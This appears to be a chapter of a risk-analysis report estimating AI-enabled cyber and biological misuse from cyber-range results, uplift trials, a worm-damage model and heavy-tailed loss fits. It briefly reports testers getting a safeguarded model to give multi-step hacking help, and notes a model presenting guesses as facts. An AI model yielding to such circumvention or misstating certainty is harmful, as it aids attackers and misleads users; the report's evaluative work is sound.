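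Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first AI system to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes AISI's result for that model, which was also 6 of 10. *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes AISI's figure for Claude Opus 5 as 8 of 10.

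The table adds an exact 95% confidence interval for each count.

| Model | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

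The top of the interval around 2 of 10 is about 20 times its bottom. That alone would give an analyst who used this result a twentyfold uncertainty in expected harm. Even 2 of 10 and 6 of 10 aren't clearly different, because two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in six.

About 250 attempts would narrow the interval around a 20% success rate to roughly 15–25%, and at $85 each they would cost only about $21,000.

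Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes the whole sequence. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 20% of the time would pass each step 95.1% of the time, and one that finished 60% of the time would pass each step 98.4% of the time. An analyst who tested each step separately would have to measure each success rate to within a percentage point or two to tell these models apart, so it is better to run the whole sequence. In practice, some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a result whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

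Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a different test, in which OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems (38%) and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 32–45% and 11–20%, so the improvement is too large to be chance. But the challenges vary in difficulty, and a harder or easier set would give a different percentage, so 38% is not the chance that a typical attack succeeds.

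### Why a range is easier than a defended company

AISI's ranges are small and have no active defenders. The software records suspicious activity, but nobody acts on it, and the AI is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The AI also starts with access to the network. A completion rate therefore estimates the probability of reaching the data given initial access and nobody trying to stop the attack. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public proxy for this kind of capability, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals succeed.

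The ransomware model described earlier allows a rough comparison. Its baseline probabilities for professional criminals attacking real firms multiply to 13% across the stages from running malicious code to copying data out. A completion rate of 60% is 4.5 times as high, but not all of that difference can be credited to AI, because the range has no defenders and their absence could explain much of it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know how often human attackers complete the same range without it. AISI's 20 hours is an estimate of how long experts would take, not of how many would succeed.

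Even mediocre defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting the attack down at each of the 32 steps. Only 19% of attacks would get through unnoticed, and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%.

Failure also has fewer consequences on a cyber range than in a real attack. An attacker whose AI succeeds in 20% of runs can try again, and ten independent runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But if half of all failed runs alerted the company and ended the campaign, the attacker would succeed at most a third of the time, however many runs they were willing to pay for. An attempt in a factor chain is the whole campaign, not one run of the AI, so the analyst also needs to know how many tries a real attacker gets, which can't be measured on a range.

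AISI has started to add defences to its ranges. The newer "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic protections. As of June 2026, no model had completed it, though at least one had reached step 21 of 23. The protections evidently help, but an intruder who got that far in a real company might still do damage.

Results also vary between ranges that have no defenders. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although the two models perform equally well on The Last Ones. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. Still, before applying one network's success rate to thousands of companies, risk modelers should check how well it predicts the rate on a second network.

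Some features of the tests make AI look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably produce more completions. Attackers can also choose badly defended targets. Few small firms have staff who watch their networks, so an undefended range may be a reasonable approximation of most of them. AISI judges that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, saying it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with little human guidance. That ability would raise the probability of getting in and of gaining control of more machines, but it would not necessarily help the AI stay hidden from a competent security team afterwards.

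Testers increasingly agree that tests need active defenders who respond to attacks. The RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that simpler settings are now too easy for AI and that tests should probably include such defenders. These tests cost much more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that current tests cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals". His company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

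Most capability tests also leave out the AI company's safeguards. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's hacking ability with safeguards off. In a separate test, it had an automated attacker try to get the public version, Claude Fable 5, to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker completed 5% of them, compared with 57% when it used Opus 4.8 with its standard safeguards. AISI's testers had more success with Fable 5. They got it to answer single hacking questions within hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of an attack from it. For criminals who use a company's service, the probability of success has to include the chance of getting past such safeguards. Criminals who download an open-weight model largely avoid them, and AISI found that in mid-2026 the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

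### Planning exercises and virology tests

Early experiments on biological misuse tested written plans. In 2024 RAND published a study in which small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Specialists scored how workable the plans were, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With about a dozen teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and the language models it used are long obsolete. The teams did no laboratory work, so the results apply to the planning side of operational success.

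Anthropic ran similar trials with its own models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, which bear on the knowledge needed to succeed in a laboratory, participants with AI scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as the control group.

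Ratios like these can be very uncertain. Suppose a trial has nine people per group, and the standard deviation of scores in each group is half the control group's average. A measured ratio of 1.9 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.6, so the difference between 1.82 and 1.97 could easily be due to chance.

A protocol with a higher score can also still be very unlikely to work. hugobowne, in *Section 2*, summarises a 2026 trial in which mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. If one such error would ruin the work and errors occur at random, the chance of making none is e^(−4.3), or 1.4%, with Mythos Preview and e^(−6.6), or 0.14%, with Opus 4.6. The chance of success would be about ten times higher with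 the newer model but still very low.

However, errors probably cluster, with weak participants making many and strong ones few. Under one common statistical model of clustering, the chance of making none would be 19% with the newer AI model and 13% with the older one, a relative increase of less than half. Both calculations use the same two averages, so an analyst would also need to know how many participants made no critical errors.

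Anthropic's more recent exercises involve trained biologists. In one with Mythos 5, six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team had a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outscored all three teams with one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the AI cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five if the rankings were random. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, those with specialists did slightly better. Every team had AI in both exercises, so neither measured uplift over a baseline. Graders estimated that the first set of plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise did not test this.

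In a separate trial, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

The Virology Capabilities Test puts questions directly to AI models, with no human participants using them. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search. Expert virologists, the comparison group, average 22%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 58%.

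Small differences on this test are unreliable too. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The test is relevant to laboratory success because beginners often get stuck when an experiment fails and they can't tell why. It doesn't measure whether a beginner would understand the AI's answer or could carry it out.

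Beginners get much better at computer-based biology tasks when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had language models with others who had only the internet, and reports accuracy of just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. It describes the group with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. A factor chain needs the ratio of the two accuracies, which is about 3.4. The benefit disappeared on a long-form virology test, where the group with AI scored 0.53 and the control group 0.58.

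### Beginners in a working laboratory

The strongest evidence on hands-on work comes from the trial described in the previous section, whose results forecasters tried to predict. The research organisation Active Site ran it in summer 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants had 156 hours, split into 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, to attempt five harmless tasks that stood in for more difficult work with viruses. The researchers registered the trial before it began, so they couldn't choose a favourable outcome after seeing the results.

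Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% intervals for these rates are about 1–13% and 2–15%, respectively. The interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7.

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes a gain of 10 points among science graduates, on a harder task over three months. The trial is therefore evidence that AI from mid-2025 fell short of that scenario. It provides much weaker evidence about the ratio between the two success rates, which is the quantity used in a factor chain. The results are consistent with AI having cut the chance of success to a fifth of what it was without AI, or having nearly tripled it. So few people finished that one or two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio greatly.

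People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The researchers did not observe such a rise, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

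The trial matches part of Righetti's definition of laboratory success well, since participants had a proper laboratory and didn't need to work in secret. But the tasks were easier than the full job, so the trial's success rate would be too high as an estimate for attackers. The participants were also volunteers who stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker might continue for a year, which would make the rate too low. Because these errors have opposite effects, the rate isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

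### What researchers can't test safely

On a cyber range, a computer can run most of an attack, from the first foothold to the stolen data, then reset the network and start again. Nobody gets hurt, and the software records whether each step worked. Researchers could remove much of the remaining doubt by adding defenders or by attacking real companies that have given permission. They would still need other sources to learn whether victims pay and how much recovery costs, but insurers and survey researchers already collect that information.

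In biology, researchers have to replace the dangerous work with harmless tasks and stop before the later stages. Even a perfect measurement of laboratory success would not test the estimated chances of avoiding detection and starting an epidemic. In Righetti's model, the chance of starting an epidemic is 20%, a figure that comes from private talks with experts. If the true figure were 2%, the model's overall risk estimate would be ten times too high.

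Repeating a test is also far more expensive with people than on a cyber range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 630 participants, four times as many as Active Site's trial had. At 156 hours each, they would spend almost 100,000 hours in the laboratory. On a cyber range, 250 runs at $85 each would be enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points.

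Human trials are also slower than tests in cyber ranges. Active Site's participants used AI from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. AISI reported on Mythos Preview two months later. AISI can test a new model in a range before its release, but the AI used in a laboratory trial is likely to be out of date by the time the trial is published.

Neither kind of experiment measures intent, because researchers choose the number of attempts when they recruit the volunteers and tell the AI what to attack. This matters less for cybercrime, where analysts can check a model that uses a result from a cyber range against the number of victims, than for epidemic attacks, where they have no such count.

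### Could AI remove the practical barriers?

People who worry about biological misuse can reply that the obstacle measured in the 2025 trial is temporary. An AI that understands images could watch a beginner work and correct mistakes as they happen. Laboratory robots could carry out physical steps from written instructions, so beginners' lack of hands-on skill would matter less and success would depend more on planning and troubleshooting, where AI already scores well. Test results can also change quickly. No model had completed the cyber range before April 2026, but by July one completed it in 8 of 10 attempts.

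Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical training, although it says it can't be sure the models are that capable. It bases its safeguards on this precautionary classification, which shouldn't count as a measurement of beginners' success.

In the exercises with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model made optimistic plans and sometimes presented guesses as facts. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. On an uplift scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or lower. If AI helps trained people more than beginners, the risk would shift from the millions of science graduates, who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's scenario,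 towards biology PhDs, who are far fewer.

Automation might also replace one barrier with another. A person who pays an automated laboratory to do the work needs less skill, but the laboratory's staff can check who the customers are and what they order. Laboratory success would rise and operational success might fall, so a modeller who changed only laboratory success would overstate the danger. The size of any fall would depend on how carefully such laboratories make these checks.

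Repeating Active Site's trial with current AI would test the first half of the argument. With groups of the same size, the trial would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 25%, but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling to about 13%. Adding a third group with access to automated equipment could test the second half.

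## Computer worms, a cyber risk with few events and very large losses

Some cyber risks have little historical data. Since 2009, only two data-damaging computer worms have caused losses of $1 billion or more, and both struck in 2017 using tools from the same leak. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that AI able to write the most powerful kind of hacking code would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from such worms. Like the epidemic model, the paper's model relies heavily on judgments about who would launch an attack. This suggests that how much a model relies on judgment depends more on how rare the event is than on whether it is cyber or biological.

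### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. A data-damaging worm also wipes, encrypts or corrupts files on the computers it reaches. WannaCry, which the United States blames on North Korea, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher triggered an off switch in its code. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, infected about 670,000 and spread to foreign companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. Both worms used code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017.

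Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. For NotPetya they rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and estimated another $7.3 billion at those companies' customers. This total may be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. A rough correction for Ukraine raises it to $17 billion. But a separate calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide.

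The figure for WannaCry is even weaker. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion, which is probably too high because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. Scaling up from losses at English hospitals gives about $1 billion. However, a footnote in the same report gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion, based on scaling up two estimates of the English health service's losses (£5.9 million and £92 million) in proportion to the world economy. This method probably overestimates the total because the health service was one of the best-known victims, but the highest estimate is still almost 70 times the lowest.

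Published figures for older worms are even less reliable. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the losses from a worm called SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and a later dataset lists them at $65 billion. Many of the early figures came from mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and, according to its critics, inflated its numbers to attract publicity.

Both 2017 worms could have done far more harm with small changes. WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that pace, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours and, at a constant cost per computer, caused $3.9 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think this figure is much too high, because defenders would have disconnected their systems and because a firm that loses a tenth of its computers may already have to shut down. Scaling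 NotPetya's damage in Ukraine up to the whole world gives $25 billion or $408 billion, depending on the method, and scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $100 billion for a worst case in 2017. Security has improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

### Five classes of attacker

The model divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, it multiplies capability, the chance that an attacker could build a data-damaging worm within a year, by willingness, the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch one if able. It then combines the classes:

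chance of a class attacking (p) = capability × willingness

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

Adding the five chances together would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The table gives the median answers for a world with no further progress in AI, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters. Each figure in the capability column is the product of two medians, one for writing the powerful code that lets the worm spread and one for building the rest of the worm.

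| Class | Estimated number | Willingness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | about 0% for all three |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.01% / 0% / 0.04% |
| Groups of about ten, such as major criminal gangs | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 2% / 0.05% / 13% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 15% / 67% |
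| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia | 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 92% / 94% |

Putting these medians into the formula gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti say the three groups broadly agree on the size of the risk, but the experts' estimate is about nine times theirs. The groups also disagree about which actors pose the most risk. Leading states account for most of it in Halstead and Righetti's and the experts' answers, while criminal gangs and second-tier states account for most of it in the superforecasters' answers.

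Two major worms in 16 years suggest a rate of about 13% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 45%. All three estimates fall inside that range, though the experts' figure of 38% is near the top. At that rate, we would expect six major worms in 16 years, with only a 3% chance of two or fewer. Even this comparison overstates the strength of the record, because both worms depended on the same leak and so weren't independent events.

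The formula also works badly for large groups. Suppose AI enables 2% of professional hackers to build a worm, and at least one professional hacker is almost certainly willing to release it. The formula gives about a 2% chance of an attack, which is right if exactly one hacker is willing. If 100 are willing and their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them can build the worm is 87%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone in a class has the same ability. But in its AI scenario, a quarter of professional hackers can write the necessary code, so they can't all be equally able. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti suggest that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model could greatly underestimate the risk from individual hackers.

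### Why the model stops at the first attack

The model covers only the first major worm in a year because that attack would change the chance of another. Firms might tighten their security, as Microsoft did in 2003 when it introduced regular updates in response to a series of worms. Other attackers might also copy the first worm. Halstead and Righetti see no good way to model these reactions. They add that AI companies' safety policies are mainly meant to prevent sudden disasters, for which the first attack matters most.

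Leaving out later attacks in a year makes little difference when attacks are rare. If attacks occur independently and there is a 10% chance of at least one in a year, the average number per year is 0.105. If the chance is 80%, the average is 1.6, so a model that counts only the first attack leaves out about half of them. The simplification works better for the baseline than for a world where AI has made worms common.

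### Evidence about willingness

The ransomware model has no separate factor for willingness, because many criminals already carry out such attacks. For worms, analysts have to estimate what people would do if they gained an ability that most of them lack. They have some evidence from 1999 to 2004, when security was weaker and individuals released many worms, some apparently just to show off their skill. With perhaps a million hobbyists in the world, it's reasonable to assume that at least one would do so again.

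Leading states have been able to build such worms for decades, but they have launched only one major data-damaging worm in 26 years, or about 4% a year. At the experts' rate of 35% a year, there would have been about nine. The experts may expect states to become more aggressive, but past events give little support for such a high figure.

The evidence is much thinner for criminal gangs and second-tier states. When a group doesn't attack, analysts often can't tell whether it was unwilling or unable. No second-tier state launched a major worm between 1998 and 2009, and from this Halstead and Righetti derive an upper limit of 8% a year, or one attack in 12 years. By the 3/n rule described earlier, the 95% upper limit for 12 years without an attack is about 25% a year, and it would be higher if North Korea lacked the ability for part of that time.

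Halstead and Righetti rate their confidence in these willingness estimates as low, yet their 90% interval for both criminal gangs and second-tier states is only 2% to 5%. The superforecasters' median for criminal gangs is 90%. Halstead and Righetti argue that gangs avoid indiscriminate damage because it attracts the police and can anger the governments that shelter them. The group behind an earlier worm, Conficker, seems to have left its network of infected computers largely unused for this reason. This is a good reason to estimate well below 90%, but it doesn't justify such a narrow range.

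### What AI would add

In the AI scenario, a study finds that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone can write the most powerful kind of exploit after three months of full-time work with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the most powerful kind can take over widely used systems without their users doing anything. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

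On these assumptions, the factor model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The survey also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. Their median answers for 2026 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance with AI | 41% | 15% |
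| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage with AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Experts and superforecasters both thought AI would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage, although they disagreed about the baseline. Experts expected AI to multiply total damage by about 4.5, and superforecasters expected it to do so by about 3.3.

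In dollars, the direct estimates rise by $52 billion and $23 billion, far more than the factor model's $1–10 billion, partly because they cover every worm in the year, while the factor model covers only the first. The factor model assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, whereas respondents giving a total could allow for better defences.

Much of the gap may come from comparing medians with averages. Halstead and Righetti report the factor model's results as medians, but the survey totals are averages over possible levels of damage. If damage per attack has a 90% interval of $1 billion to $150 billion and is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the median damage is about $12 billion and the average is about $39 billion. Multiplying the average by the 38% and 26% calculated above gives $15 billion and $10 billion a year, the same baseline totals as in the direct survey.

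The exact match is a coincidence, since the direct totals allow for roughly a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which the factor model barely includes. But the match still weakens Halstead and Righetti's conclusion that the direct baselines are implausible because past worms caused only about $1 billion a year in damage. The respondents' own factor estimates imply much the same totals. The damage range also starts at $1 billion in one chapter and $10 billion in another. Starting at $10 billion triples the median but raises the average only from $39 billion to $54 billion.

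The survey was also small. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents and gave the direct estimates. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17 and gave the estimates of capability and willingness. Only four of those 17 were experts, so one different answer could have moved the experts' medians considerably. The respondents never discussed their answers with each other. They also didn't see the authors' numbers, so their answers are more independent than those of the epidemic model's reviewers. But where the evidence on capability was unclear, the authors moved their own estimates towards the survey's, so agreement between the two on those figures means little.

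Respondents disagreed most about the willingness of states and the abilities of mid-level attackers. Some experts gave second-tier states a 1–5% chance of being able to write the necessary exploit within a year, while several others put it above 50%.

### Between ransomware and epidemics

The worm model has something in common with both of the models described earlier.

| | Ransomware against small firms | Data-damaging worms | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
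|---|---|---|---|
| Successes on record | Thousands | Two since 2009 | None known |
| Attempts | Inferred from the size of criminal groups and the number of victims | Judged, with past worms as a guide | Judged from plots, beliefs and a survey |
| Success probability | Judged, but victim numbers are a check | Judged, but researchers can test the skills safely | Judged, with harmless laboratory tasks covering one part |
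| Harm per success | Victim surveys | Disputed estimates for two attacks, plus insurers' scenarios | Death tolls of natural pandemics |

Worms work like ransomware in that both use software flaws. But modelers can correct a ransomware model with data from thousands of victims, while they have only two major worms to learn from. If the true rate of major worms were 25% a year instead of 13%, we would expect four in 16 years, but there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer.

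Worms are closer to epidemics in how hard it is to estimate the number of attempts. Righetti, who also co-wrote the worm study, estimated how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and two of his estimates differed by a factor of 30. Estimates of criminal gangs' willingness to release a worm differ by a factor of more than 20. In both models, a large part of the risk depends on what people would do with an ability they don't yet have.

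Rarity doesn't fully explain why the risk models differ. Two past successes are much more informative than none, because they show that an attack can pass every stage and roughly what it costs. The 2017 leak also showed what can happen when one barrier is removed. It gave everyone the same powerful exploits, and two states soon used them in destructive worms, but no individual or criminal gang is known to have released anything as damaging. The rest of the work was evidently hard too, at least in the few months before most firms had installed the fix. Nothing comparable has happened in biology.

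### After the survey

The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary (a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030). Both forecasts came before Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late. When Anthropic tested its models on writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

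This doesn't show that the AI scenario has already come true. None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed had every feature in their definition, and expert teams with large computing budgets produced them, not moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic also initially limited Mythos to about 150 organisations that defend computer systems, whereas the scenario assumes that anyone can download the AI. Halstead and Righetti still can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their definition. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, as AISI found in mid-2026, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills would appear by about the end of 2026.

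A different kind of worm may not need such a powerful exploit. Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype worm, kept in an isolated virtual environment, that uses AI to look for different weaknesses as it spreads, so it doesn't depend on a single flaw. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that rewrite their own code after release, but acknowledge that such worms could become dangerous at a lower level of AI capability. If so, an AI system could fail their test for powerful exploits and still help someone launch a very damaging worm.

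## How the largest events shape the average

In both domains, a few very large events can account for most of the harm. The average harm per successful attack therefore depends on events too rare to appear in a short record, so analysts who agree about ordinary attacks can still disagree widely about the average. Studies of past events suggest that the number of victims in a cyber incident has about as heavy a tail as the number of deaths in an epidemic. The domains differ more in how much of the tail people have observed and how far it extends.

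### Power laws

In the worm model, the median damage per attack was about $12 billion but the average was about $39 billion. No single number can describe harm like that, so analysts need a full distribution, the curve that Kaplan and Garrick asked for. A common choice for heavy tails is the power law:

P(harm > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the size of the smallest event the law covers, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Events above $10 billion are a tenth as common as events above $1 billion if α is 1, and a hundredth as common if α is 2.

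When α is above 1, the average harm is m × α / (α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. The variance, which measures how widely events spread around the average, is infinite when α is 2 or below.

Suppose the smallest event costs $1 million. With α = 2.5, the worst 1% of events each cost more than $6.3 million and together account for about 6% of all the harm. With α = 1.1, the worst 1% each cost more than $66 million and together account for about 66%. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the general formula, in which the worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^((α − 1)/α) of the total.

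| α | Median | Average | Variance | Share held by the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $1.3 million | $1.7 million | Finite | 6% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | Infinite | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | Infinite | 66% |
| 0.7 | $2.7 million | Infinite | Infinite | Approaches 100% as events accumulate |

No real event causes infinite harm, but when the formula gives an infinite average, as it does with α = 0.7, the average of past events never settles. Collecting ten times as many events typically raises it by a factor of about 2.7, because the larger sample contains larger extremes. With α = 1.1 the average does settle, but halving its error takes about 2,000 times as many events. If the variance were finite, four times as many would be enough.

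### Fits to cyber losses

Early research on data breaches found heavy tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per breach. The exponent was much the same for organisations of different types and sizes.

However, the number of records stolen is only a rough guide to financial loss. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fitted a curve to financial losses from a database of 60,985 complaints to the French police. For losses above about €10,000, the top 3.4%, the exponent was 1.23. The curve implies that these losses average about €53,000, three times their median, and that the largest 1% of them make up about 42% of their total.

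Comparable figures for companies are scarce. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) could use only 3,792 of 132,126 events from the commercial database Advisen, because the rest lacked a loss figure or details about the company. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), which also used Advisen data, found heavy-tailed losses across types of cyber event and business sectors. If companies disclose large losses more often than small ones, such data will make the tail look heavier than it is.

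These studies mostly count losses one organisation at a time, while a catastrophe would hit many at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, therefore looked for events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to group more than 5,000 claims into over 150 events. Policy limits hide the full loss, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The exponent was 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare. (They report 1.74, the exponent of the density curve, which is always higher by 1. One of their equations uses 1.74 where it needs 0.74, but the result printed beside it is right.)

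The largest event in their data was the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Counting it as a $2 billion loss, they expect a $200 billion event about once in 206 years. That figure, the average waiting time across 10,000 refits to resampled data, is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes the danger look smaller than averaging yearly chances does. If half the fits gave one event in 20 years and half gave one in 392, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6%, or one event in 38 years.

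Past losses are another reason for doubt. Henderson and colleagues compare their model with the catalogue of cyber catastrophes that Johansmeyer compiled in *Rewriting History* (2026). If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the catalogue contains nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much, whereas their model predicts about one. They reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses date from 1998 to 2004. The disputed worm estimates described earlier come from the same years, so the catalogue may overstate the early losses.

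The choice of curve also matters, because a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, fits the claims data at least as well as the power law but makes extreme events rarer. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found the same ambiguity in hacking incidents, which a log-normal and a power law with an upper limit fitted equally well.

### Fits to epidemic deaths

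In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb estimate an exponent of about 0.62, so the average would be infinite if nothing limited the death toll. They cap the death toll at the world population of 7.7 billion, which gives an average of 7 million.

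The tail estimate uses only about 25 epidemics, those with more than 200,000 deaths. Its standard error implies a 95% interval for the exponent of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the data don't rule out a finite average even without the cap.

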